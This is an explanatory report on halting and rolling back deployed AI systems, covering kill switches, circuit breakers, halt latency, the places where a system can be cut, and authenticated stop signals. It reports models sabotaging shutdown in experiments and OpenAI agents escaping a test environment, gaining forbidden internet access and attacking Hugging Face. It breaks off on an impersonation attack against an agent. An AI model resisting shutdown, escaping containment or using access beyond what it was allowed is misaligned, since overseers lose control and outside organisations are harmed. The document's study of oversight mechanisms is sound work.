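# Halting and rolling back deployed AI systems: technical stops, automatic triggers and slow legal orders

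## What it means to halt or roll back a deployed AI system

Halting a deployed AI system means interrupting all or part of its operation. Rolling it back means returning the system, or the records it has changed, to an earlier known state. An organisation may need to do either when a system that passed its tests begins to do harm in use. The two are easy to confuse because engineers often do both within the same hour.

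In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide 2,000 claims for housing support each working day, and the system normally refuses about 300 of them. One Monday a contractor installs a new version of the model. Refusals rise to 500 a day because the new version misreads the payslips of people with two part-time jobs, and the extra 200 people refused each day are entitled to the money. The agency takes three weeks to act, and by then the system has made 30,000 decisions, including 3,000 wrongful refusals.

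A full halt ends the wrongful refusals, but it also ends the 1,800 correct decisions the system was making every day. Claims pile up, and people who would have had their money next week wait for a caseworker. A restriction is milder. The agency lets the system keep approving claims but no longer lets it refuse them, so caseworkers have 500 files a day to read instead of 2,000. That works here because only the refusals are faulty. If the new version had also been approving fraudulent claims, the restriction would not have stopped them.

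Rollback restores the previous version of the model. This fixes new decisions if the model caused the errors, but if employers had changed the format of their payroll data, the old version might make the same mistakes. Rollback also does nothing for the 3,000 people already wrongly refused. The agency could restore its whole claims database from a three-week-old backup, but that would also erase 27,000 correct decisions. Someone therefore has to find the 3,000 wrong decisions among 7,500 refusals, reopen each file and pay arrears. Paying arrears is a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one that nobody can delete, but it will not return a flat that a tenant lost in the second week.

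### How a deployed system is put together

The core of such a system is the model, a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Running the model is called inference. The developer is the organisation that trained the model and usually runs it for others. EU law has a separate term, provider, for the party that places a system on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the benefits agency.

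The model reads a claim and produces a line of text that amounts to "refuse, income above the limit". A conventional program reads that line, writes the refusal into the database and has a letter sent. The program can do this because it holds credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program use an account or service. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), bases much of its argument on this division, in which a model emits a request that becomes an action only when a program carries it out. The same division applies to an agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers and accounts. An agent's "program" is several pieces of software, including the one that drives the model and the connectors that link it to its tools.

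The program is therefore a good place to impose a halt. If an engineer revokes its credential for the claims database, the model can keep producing refusals, but none will reach a claimant. Telling the model to stop is much weaker, because the instruction is just another input. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97% of runs, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. The scenarios were artificial and don't show how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. Even output that resists shutdown has no effect until a program executes it.

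This reassurance holds only if the people who want the halt control the program. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face controlled neither the model nor the software driving it. By Perez's account, it stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

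The program runs on servers, which need specialised chips and electricity. Different firms often control these layers. In the benefits case, suppose the agency owns the database, a contractor runs the program, a developer supplies the model over the internet, and the developer rents its servers from a cloud company. Each of them can stop part of the system, but few can stop only the part that needs stopping. The developer can withdraw the faulty version, but every other customer using that version loses it too. The cloud company can switch off machines, but it probably doesn't know which ones are handling housing claims.

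*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given level, and warns that this may not be the developer. Interventions at every level can be narrow or broad. A network operator can block one internet address or many connections, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole site. Whoever orders a shutdown has to work out where the incident is coming from, which mechanism will end it with the least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to contact them. In an emergency, finding the right contact may take longer than the shutdown itself.

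### Kill switches, circuit breakers and safe states

A kill switch is a mechanism by which an authorised person or body can halt a system on demand. A circuit breaker halts or limits a system automatically when a measured value crosses a set threshold. If the agency had fitted a breaker that tripped whenever refusals passed 20% of a day's claims, it would have tripped on the first Monday, when they reached 25%. People often blur the two terms. Feldgoise and colleagues, for example, illustrate kill switches with the safety systems that shut down refineries and chemical plants when hazardous conditions arise. The distinction matters because the two fail for different reasons. A kill switch can fail because nobody with the authority to use it is available and aware of the problem, while a circuit breaker can fail because someone chose the wrong threshold months earlier.

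Since 2024, machine-learning researchers have also used "circuit breakers" in a separate sense, for a training method that makes a model refuse to produce harmful outputs or break off in the middle of one. The training redirects the internal activity that would lead to, say, instructions for a weapon, so that it leads to something harmless. This changes what a model will produce but does not interrupt a running system. It would not have helped the agency either, because a wrongful refusal of housing support reads exactly like a correct one.

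In a safe state, a halted system does no further harm and the halt itself causes none. For example, if the program that decides new claims also releases monthly payments to existing tenants, switching it off on the last day of the month leaves thousands of people short of rent. A safe state for this system might be one in which existing payments continue at the last confirmed amount, new claims go to caseworkers and no refusal letters are sent. Someone has to design that arrangement before an emergency. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar and mentions a safe state, but Perez complains that it does not define one.

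Designers must also decide what happens when the control signal disappears. Suppose the program must get permission from a control server every few minutes to continue, and the connection drops. A program that fails closed will stop. This is often the careful choice, but it means that a broken cable can suspend housing support for a city. A program that fails open will keep running, so anyone can disable the kill switch by cutting the cable.

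### Four questions about any halt

Perez argues that talk of kill switches makes stopping sound like an engineering problem, when much of the difficulty is legal and institutional. *The Law of Stop* sets out four questions that any arrangement for stopping has to answer:

- What can anyone technically stop? Perez calls this "technical affordances". It covers the point of interruption, the speed and the collateral harm.
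- Who may stop it, and against whose objection? This is "interruption authority".
- What evidence justifies stopping it? Perez's term is "epistemic triggers".
- Whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a halt? This is "epistemic standing".

The last two could easily account for most of the agency's three weeks. The contractor's engineer can revoke a credential in a minute but has no authority to decide to do so. The head of the agency has that authority but sees only a monthly summary. In the first week, an adviser at a housing charity spots the pattern of the two part-time jobs and writes to the agency. Her letter joins a queue of complaints because nobody has decided that an outsider's observation can be grounds for a halt.

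A dispute in June 2026 involved all four. Three days after Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model to the public, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access by foreign nationals to that model and to the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could cut access but had no technical means of sorting users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and the restriction became a full halt. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. Perez reads the dispute as mainly about standing, meaning who should have the last word on whether the model was safe. Global access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the method.

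Perez also looked for the missing element in past cases, using two language models from rival laboratories to classify some 1,400 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, under rules fixed beforehand. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that passed screening. Where a stop had been possible but did not occur, the missing element varied with the kind of harm. For deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring, it was mostly legal authority. Somebody could have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to do so. For vehicles and robots, it was mostly technical capacity. The database includes only reported incidents, so the 80% figure does not measure AI harm in general. The contrast between the two groups is more useful. It suggests that an agency deciding benefit claims should check who has authority to intervene before it buys more engineering.

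The four questions are about stopping a system, so they don't cover the 3,000 old refusals. Perez treats repair separately, as one of the things the law must prepare for in case a stop fails or comes too late.

### Origins of the idea

Most people picture the emergency stop on factory machinery. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of ISO 13850, was based on a 1992 European standard. The 1996 edition specifies a red actuator, on a yellow background where practicable, within easy reach of the operator and anyone else who may need it. The third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop be available at all times and override every other function, and that it last until a person resets it by hand. Resetting must not restart the machine. The standard also forbids designers from substituting the emergency stop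 for other safeguards.

One of its clauses, which is harder to apply to AI, requires designers to build the emergency stop so that a person deciding whether to press it need not consider the consequences. The designers must consider them beforehand, which in effect settles most of Perez's questions, and the stop must not create new hazards. An AI system whose sudden halt would leave tenants without rent money does not meet this requirement, however quickly it stops.

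AI policy took up the vocabulary in 2024, loosely at first. On 21 May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai signed voluntary safety commitments. *Fortune* reported the agreement under the headline *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'* (Sloan, 2024). The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the companies' commitments to "halt their models" where they present extreme risks.

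*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the copy held by the policy archive AGORA, commits companies to set risk thresholds and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below them. This is a promise to withhold a system, though another phrase, about continuing to "further develop and deploy" only while risks stay below the thresholds, could be read generously to cover withdrawing a model already in service. Even so, the commitments do not require companies to be able to stop a running system, or specify who would stop it or how fast.

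The California Legislature came closer that summer with its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to build in the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations at a cost above $100 million, with a lower threshold for models made by modifying one of these. A full shutdown meant ending the model's training and the operation of every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. It did not cover a copy that somebody else had downloaded and was running on their own servers. The bill set no time limit for "promptly", but developers would have had to describe in detail the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown.

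SB 1047 also differed from the machinery standard on who weighs the consequences of a shutdown. The bill would have required developers to consider how shutting down a model could disrupt critical infrastructure. That is sensible where hospitals or power companies depend on the model, but developers would have had to make a hard judgement within minutes, when they were least able to make it well. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

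Two years later Newsom returned to the idea. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that he had asked for recommendations on how to require a kill switch, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the proposals of 18 November 2026 would require companies to develop independently checked protocols for shutting down their models. They would also give the state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, a decision the 2024 shutdown clause had left to the developer. The proposals are not yet law.

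## Measuring the delay between the first harm and an effective stop

Halt latency is the time from the first harm to the moment the harmful activity stops. An organisation can easily underestimate it by measuring from when it noticed the problem, although people had already been suffering for weeks, to when a manager gave the order to stop, although the system was still working through its queue.

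The delay has six parts, which in the benefits agency look like this:

- Detecting: somebody, or some monitoring program, notices that the refusals look wrong.
- Attributing: somebody works out that the new version of the model is responsible, rather than the payroll data.
- Deciding: a person with authority concludes that the evidence justifies a halt.
- Ordering: the decision becomes an instruction that the contractor has to obey. Inside one organisation this may take a phone call, but between opponents it may take a lawsuit.
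- Transmitting: the signal reaches the program and takes effect.
- Finishing work in progress: refusals that the program has already sent to the printers still go out unless somebody intercepts them.

These steps don't always happen in order. An agency can halt the system first and look for the cause afterwards, so attribution doesn't add to the delay. But a wrong diagnosis can force everyone to start over.

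### What each day of delay costs

Suppose the agency's system has a steadier fault than the payslip error. It runs every day of the year and makes 2,000 decisions a day, of which 5% wrongly go against the claimant. That is 100 wrongful decisions a day. When harm arrives at a constant rate, the total is

H = r × T

where H is the total harm (here the number of wrongful decisions), r is the rate (100 a day) and T is the halt latency in days, with all six parts added together.

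Harm may also grow while everyone waits, for instance because claimants' working lives drift further from the data that the developer used to train the model. If the rate grows by a steady proportion each day, the total is

H = (r<sub>0</sub> / g) × (e<sup>gT</sup> − 1)

Here r<sub>0</sub> is the rate at the start, g is the daily growth as a fraction (0.002 for 0.2%), and e is the constant, about 2.718, used to describe continuous growth. After t days the rate is r<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gt</sup>, and the formula adds up that rate from the first day to day T.

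| Time from first harm to effective stop | Wrongful decisions at a constant 100 a day | Wrongful decisions if the rate grows by 0.2% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 0.7 on average | 0.7 on average |
| One day | 100 | 100 |
| 21 days | 2,100 | 2,145 |
| Two years | 73,000 | about 165,000 |

At 0.2% growth a day, the daily number of wrong decisions takes nearly a year to double. This growth hardly changes the total after 21 days but more than doubles it after two years. By then the system is getting about 430 of its 2,000 daily decisions wrong, more than a fifth. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because the system cannot get more than 2,000 decisions wrong a day.

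Suppose the two years pass because the agency refuses to act and claimants have to obtain a court order. Meanwhile, the contractor installs a kill switch that cuts transmission time from ten minutes to one second. At the constant rate of 100 wrongful decisions a day, the new switch prevents 0.7 of the 73,000 wrongful decisions. A switch that saved a whole day would prevent 100, while getting the order a month sooner would prevent about 3,000, even with the old switch.

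The formula can also be used to find the longest acceptable delay. If an agency will tolerate at most 500 wrongful decisions and the system makes 100 a day, the six parts of the delay can total no more than five days (500 ÷ 100). If managers see refusal figures only once a month, they may exceed that limit before anyone opens the report.

Counting decisions understates the harm of long delays, because people who have been refused remain without the money. If r people are wrongly refused each day and nobody corrects any of the errors before the halt on day T, claimants spend a total of roughly r × T² / 2 days wrongly unpaid. A 21-day delay comes to about 22,000 person-days. A two-year delay is about 35 times as long and comes to nearly 27 million person-days, about 1,200 times as many.

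### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

How much each minute of delay matters depends on the rate of harm. Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. The software was conventional rather than AI, but few failures have such a detailed public account of how the time was spent. The account is in the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

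The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. From 27 July Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag, an on/off setting, that had once activated the old function.

The old function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. As a result, when orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server on 1 August, the function kept sending new orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

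Knight could have detected the fault before the market opened at 9:30. An internal system sent staff 97 e-mails from about 8:01 that named the router and the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff noticed a large volume of positions building up in a holding account, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from because the account collected them from several sources. The monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, and under heavy trading it lagged and gave inaccurate figures.

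Knight also had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working properly. This made matters worse, because further orders then activated the old function on those servers too.

Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $10 million a minute. It realised the loss on billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and the botched repair probably made the later minutes more expensive than the earlier ones. At the average rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have kept the loss to about $50 million. The router normally accounted for about 1% of all trading in listed US shares, and customers with valid orders would have had to wait, but losses of $10 million a minute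 plainly justified that disruption.

A switch that worked one minute faster would thus have saved Knight about $10 million. At the benefits agency, stopping one minute sooner prevents an average of 0.07 wrongful decisions. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement with Knight more than 14 months after the loss, far too late to reduce it. This was the SEC's first enforcement action under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

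### Finding the source: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

Knight's staff knew that the runaway orders came from their own firm, but in the intrusion at Hugging Face, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew at first that the agents were OpenAI's.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that the company had detected and responded to an intrusion earlier that week. Its security team could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it used. To reconstruct the attack, the team used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The analysis was delayed because the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests, as the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The team then switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

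OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August with its side of the chronology. On 17 July, after learning of the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led its security staff to suspicious activity in OpenAI's own research systems, but nothing yet linked that activity to Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation. The companies linked the activity to the break-in by comparing records that neither could have fully interpreted alone.

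The four days in Perez's account run from Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July to this discovery on 20 July. Attribution took seven days from the end of the intrusion on 13 July, and nine days from the start of the compromise on 11 July. OpenAI (2026) publicly announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Attribution still mattered after Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, because the agents were still running. They kept attacking OpenAI's research network until 19 July, when OpenAI began stopping the test they were running in. It blocked the test entirely on 20 July. By 23 July it had reports that all work involving the main model's family had stopped, but on 29 July it found one more version running and shut it down. This last known shutdown came ten days after OpenAI first acted to stop the test. Measuring only to 20 July would leave out half of the delay between the end of the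 intrusion and that shutdown.

OpenAI had also had earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment, and responders traced it to the same kind of test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In late May a different team had noticed agents communicating without permission and gaining forbidden internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not recognise the significance of this. The people who could decide on a wider halt therefore understood the problem only weeks after a team had detected it.

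OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It is less clear whether an earlier halt would have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI interrupted its cybersecurity tests after the outage but resumed them on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The incident is weak evidence about how often deployed products behave this way, because the models were under internal test with reduced safeguards. It is much stronger evidence about attribution, because both companies had expert security teams and good records, which many victims of a deployed system would lack.

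### Harms too small to notice and too fast to judge

Perez argues that existing legal institutions are weakest when small harms need stopping before they add up, and when a catastrophe unfolds too quickly for a court or agency to assemble the evidence. Efforts to halt a system may never get past the detection stage if the harms are small, and fast harms are over before a person has decided whether to halt it.

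At the benefits agency, each wrongly refused claimant sees only their own letter. If one in 50 of them appeals, the agency receives two extra appeals a day, mixed in with appeals from people whom the system refused correctly. If an appeal takes 60 days, the agency will have made 6,000 wrongful decisions before it confirms the first error. A successful appeal corrects only one person's case, so the system's error rate stays at 5%.

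Slow growth is even harder to spot. At 0.2% a day, 100 wrongful decisions become 100.2 the next day, so no single day's increase makes the problem obvious. Perez describes a similar pattern in an AI assistant that drifts beyond its task through a series of reasonable steps, none of which would justify a halt on its own. He cites work by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor that followed the whole sequence caught about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred.

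The agency can do much the same by having a caseworker recheck a random sample of decisions. If she rechecks 40 a day, she should find two errors on an average day, and the chance that she finds none in two days is below 2%. This could cut detection time from months to days at modest cost, if the errors are recognisable from the file. The agency would still have to choose a threshold for halting the system, because a single error would not prove that a halt is needed.

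Sampling would have been too slow at Knight, where the router completed about 1,500 trades a second. The holding account had a $2 million limit, but the firm had not connected it to any automatic control. Over 45 minutes, Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At that average pace, the positions would have exceeded the limit in roughly one second. If someone had needed ten seconds to read a warning, the router would have completed about 15,000 more trades in that time.

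A system that can cause harm this fast should have a circuit breaker. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that, according to the SEC, shut down automatically when they breached set profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no such protection.

Where a human has to stay involved, the designer can instead reduce r, the rate of harm, so that less harm occurs during the unavoidable delay. A cap on order volume that held Knight's losses to $100,000 a minute would have limited the total loss from a 45-minute failure to $4.5 million. But such a cap also slows legitimate trading on a busy day.

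After the July intrusion, which had spread over a weekend, Hugging Face improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This helps greatly against an attack that lasts days. In a failure like Knight's, however, $30 million would already be lost by the time a responder arrived after three minutes. If an agent deletes the only copy of a record, the harm is complete in one action and a faster halt would not help, so the system has to require approval before the agent acts.

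## Choosing where in the system to cut

A halt takes effect at one point in the system, and work already past that point continues. When an agent buys something, the model decides on the purchase, the program sends the order through its tools, and a supplier's warehouse fills it. Switching off the model after the supplier has accepted the order does not stop the delivery.

### Six places to interrupt an agent

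Perez lists six places to halt an AI system: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the chips in those servers, and the power supply.

The developer can stop the model from producing output for one customer or for everyone. The agent then makes no new decisions, but the program may still carry out instructions the model has already issued. Withdrawing a whole model hurts every customer who relies on it, as happened with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

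The deployer usually controls the interfaces through which the agent uses a database, a mailbox or a payment account. Cutting one rarely hurts anyone outside the deployer's organisation, and the agent can carry on with its other work. But it may retry, or reach the same result through a different tool.

Shutting down the program's server closes all of these routes at once. The deployer or its cloud company can do this, but it also stops any other programs on the same machine. The model stays available to its other users, and a person or a scheduled job can start the program again elsewhere.

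The model normally runs on servers the developer controls, separate from the program. Shutting down those servers cuts off all the customers they serve, but the program keeps running and its tools finish requests they already received. If only one customer's agent is misbehaving, the developer does much less damage by refusing that customer's requests.

A control built into the chips could stop a model even if the machine's owner refused to. The chip maker or a regulator would hold that control, and using it would cut off service to everyone sharing the chip. Existing export controls don't provide such a control, because they govern who may acquire a chip, not what it runs afterwards.

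The power supply belongs to the utility and the data-centre operator. Cutting the grid connection may not shut down a large data centre, because large data centres have generators. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, cite two recent events in which on-site backup kept data centres running after they lost grid power. Gottlieb reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that some sites ran on backup for several days after a substation fire in Virginia in 2025. Grid authorities also rely on this backup power. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports that the US government authorised a power distributor to move large customers onto backup supplies if necessary.

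If the operator switches off the generators too, every tenant of the building loses service, and the cut may destroy the logs that investigators need. The cut can also disturb the grid, where supply and demand must match from moment to moment. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, calls for new reliability rules after Virginia lost more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand.

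The list leaves out the internet connection. Colgan and colleagues place compelled disconnection just before a power cut in their series of escalating responses. They warn that disconnection requires reaching many private network companies, since a single missed path can leave the system online. Perez also notes that the agents in the July intrusion communicated through a shared store of software components that they were only supposed to read. Closing that store would have been another way to interrupt them as a group.

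### Making the cut narrower

Feldgoise and colleagues arrange interventions by level, from hardware and physical infrastructure to software and communications, and add that these levels don't correspond neatly to the layers of an AI system. A cut at any level can be narrow or broad, so the choice of level doesn't determine how many people lose service.

Where to cut depends more on the kind of incident. They suggest stopping a criminal who misuses a commercial model by blocking their internet address or their access to the model. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader cuts, which different owners have to coordinate. They also ask whoever orders a shutdown how anyone will verify that it worked.

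The benefits agency could suspend its system for one disputed claim, for one office's account, or for one region where employers have changed their payroll format. It could also turn off one feature, such as refusing claims. Commercial products offer similar choices for AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account. Civic's *Revocation and Kill Switch* explains how to block an agent from deleting calendar events while letting it read and create them.

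The choices made when installing a system limit how narrow a cut can be. If ten agents share one credential, revoking it stops all ten. An agency can suspend a claims-processing program in one region only if the program records which region each claim comes from.

MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* tells administrators to register each agent under its own identity and to apply the kill-switch policy to every model proxy (a gateway between agents and a model) that they want to protect. The company told Axios that the kill order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", but an agent with access to an unprotected gateway can still reach a model.

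Revoking credentials can also take effect later than expected. Many programs use a password or key to obtain a token, a temporary pass that other services accept. Okta, which sells identity software, warns that disabling an agent in its product stops the agent from obtaining new tokens but leaves existing ones valid until they expire, unless an administrator revokes them. According to Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, revoked tokens in its product stop working at the next validation, so the delay depends on how often the service checks them.

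An organisation can also leave the agent running with read-only access. This suits an agent that makes bad changes, but it is useless against one that is leaking confidential files, because that agent can still read them.

Falling back to an older model helps only if the new model caused the fault, while handing the work to staff helps with almost any fault but requires enough people to do it. If a caseworker can decide 20 claims a day, the benefits agency needs 100 caseworkers to replace the system entirely and 25 to take over only the 500 daily refusals. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown because it could disrupt their daily work.

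### A purchasing agent with orders in the queue

Suppose a chain of care homes uses an agent to buy supplies. The agent reads the stock records and writes orders into the chain's purchasing software, a separate system that sends them to suppliers at noon. The agent can also e-mail suppliers, and it has set up three standing weekly orders on a wholesaler's website. A scheduling service starts the agent's program every day at 2 a.m.

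On Monday the wholesaler begins selling gloves in cases of ten boxes. The agent still treats each unit as one box, so its glove orders are ten times too large. By the time a manager notices, at 11:30 on Tuesday, the wholesaler has accepted 40 of these orders and is using the same inflated quantities for the standing orders. Another 25 orders are scheduled for noon. Six are for gloves, and the other 19 are correct and include Wednesday's food.

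Cutting at any of Perez's six sites does not stop the noon batch or the standing orders, because the agent has already handed them to other systems. Perez calls such effects a blind spot, which extends even to systems the deployer owns. The sites differ in what else they leave running.

| Where the chain or its suppliers make the cut | What stops | What else can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model, for this customer only | New decisions by the agent | The program retries, and uses a backup model if it has one |
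| The connection to the purchasing software | New orders through that software | The agent e-mails orders to the wholesaler |
| The program's server | The agent | The scheduling service starts the program on another server at 2 a.m. |
| The model's servers | New decisions, and other customers' work | The program retries, perhaps with a model hosted elsewhere |
| The chips | Everything running on those chips | The program, if it runs on different machines |
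| Grid power to the model's data centre | Nothing while the generators run | The model and the program |

The manager should therefore start by pausing the purchasing software's queue, which takes care of the noon deadline. TechTarget calls this kind of cut a session quarantine, which can suspend a transaction queue without crashing the agent. A buyer can then read the 25 orders and release the 19 good ones to keep the homes supplied.

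Next, an administrator revokes the agent's credentials for ordering, e-mail and the wholesaler's website, including any tokens already issued. If a token obtained at 11:35 lasts an hour and nobody revokes it, the agent can keep ordering until 12:35. The administrator leaves the agent's access to the stock records in place because reading them does no harm here. The administrator also disables the 2 a.m. job, which is less urgent but easy to forget.

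The chain's systems cannot change the wholesaler's copies of the orders, so someone has to phone the wholesaler and ask it to hold the 40 accepted orders and correct the standing ones. At noon the buyer checks that only the 19 released orders have gone out, and the next morning someone checks that the program did not start overnight.

This combination leaves the model running. The model developer couldn't have stopped the noon batch, and if the chain's rota planner uses the same account, cutting it off would disrupt the planner too. Shutting down the program's server would be a reasonable extra precaution, but it wouldn't replace any of the other steps.

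The choice would change if an intruder had taken over the agent. Even read-only access could then expose the care homes' records, so the administrator should revoke every credential and disconnect the server from the network. Leaving the server powered on would help preserve evidence. TechTarget recommends a similarly broad response when a coding agent starts calling a sensitive repository after a malware attack: blocking the repository, replacing its secrets and invalidating the agent's stored context.

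### When nobody controls every copy

The care homes have a developer, a cloud company and an administrator to call. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, for anyone to download. These developers can remove the files and warn users, but they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. If 5,000 organisations are running their own copies of a faulty model, stopping it everywhere requires each of them to halt its copy, and the developer may not know who they all are.

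Each organisation can still cut its own tools, program or server. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who considers a local cut-off "probably technically trivial" and a global one "an almost impossible thing to do". Downloadable weights remove the backstop for cases where the organisation running the model doesn't notice the harm or doesn't want to stop it. Websites that distribute models could block further downloads, but existing copies would keep working, and Perez found no AI-specific law or standard addressed to these websites.

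A developer can lose this control without publishing anything. Colgan and colleagues imagine a firm that licenses a model's private weights, adapts the model for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in rented data-centre space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations and feeds the firm false logs. The original developer has a contract with the firm but no technical means of stopping the agent, so that falls to the firm, the data-centre operator or a court.

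Finding such a system may be hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training one, and many more sites can do it. Colgan and colleagues also concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

A system on a customer's own premises raises a similar difficulty. The vendor can make the software check a licence over the internet, but a customer who controls the machine may be able to remove the check or disconnect the machine. Customers can have good reasons to want this independence. Hugging Face, for example, needed a model on its own machines to investigate the July intrusion.

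Without a central control, a halt depends on persuading many owners to act. Perez cites the precedent of Conficker, a computer worm that spread from late 2008. Containing it required voluntary work by antivirus companies, internet providers and the organisations that manage domain names. A participant later said that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

### What cloud and chip controls could reach

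Many people who download a model run it on rented machines, so cloud companies can restore some of the central control lost when a model is released for download. A company that knows which customers are using a dangerous model can stop the machines they rent, wherever the customers live, but it cannot stop computers that users own.

That reach across borders worries governments whose public services depend on foreign suppliers. According to Lawfare, the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels of assurance, with the highest requiring a supply chain free of interference from outside the EU. A public body using a service at that level would be much safer from a foreign shutdown order, but an American authority trying to stop a dangerous system running on it would need European help.

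Chip controls could in principle work on machines that their users own. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that stop working without valid authorisation, according to Axios. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank thinks they need hardening against determined attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to advanced chips would also have to coordinate so that all new ones included the mechanism. Chips already sold without it could not be controlled this way.

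Even a perfect chip control would be a poor way to single out one agent. A chip does not record whether a calculation serves a hospital or an extortionist, and it may serve both within the same second. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists chip kill switches alongside two refinements, limiting the connections between chips and classifying their work from external measurements. Limiting the connections should mainly hinder training and very large models, which spread their calculations over many chips. Classification might separate training from ordinary use, but it probably could not distinguish a hijacked purchasing agent from an honest one.

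Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, objects that such controls would burden American chip makers, raise computing costs worldwide and leave users afraid that Washington could shut down their computers. The objection has force, since the control is meant to create that power. Whether the control's benefit justifies these drawbacks depends largely on how much hardware a dangerous model needs, because the control would reach a model that requires hundreds of new chips but not one that runs on an ordinary desktop computer.

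## Sending a halt signal that is fast and authenticated

A program that receives a halt signal for an AI system needs a way to tell a genuine order from a forged one, because the signal usually arrives over a network and could come from anywhere in the world. An escalator's stop button doesn't check who pressed it, and Perez notes that a needless stop can injure riders, but a prankster has to be there in person.

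### An agent that obeyed a copied name

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents e-mail accounts, file storage and wide control over their own virtual machines, and let people talk to them on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. One researcher repeatedly asked an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and asked again.

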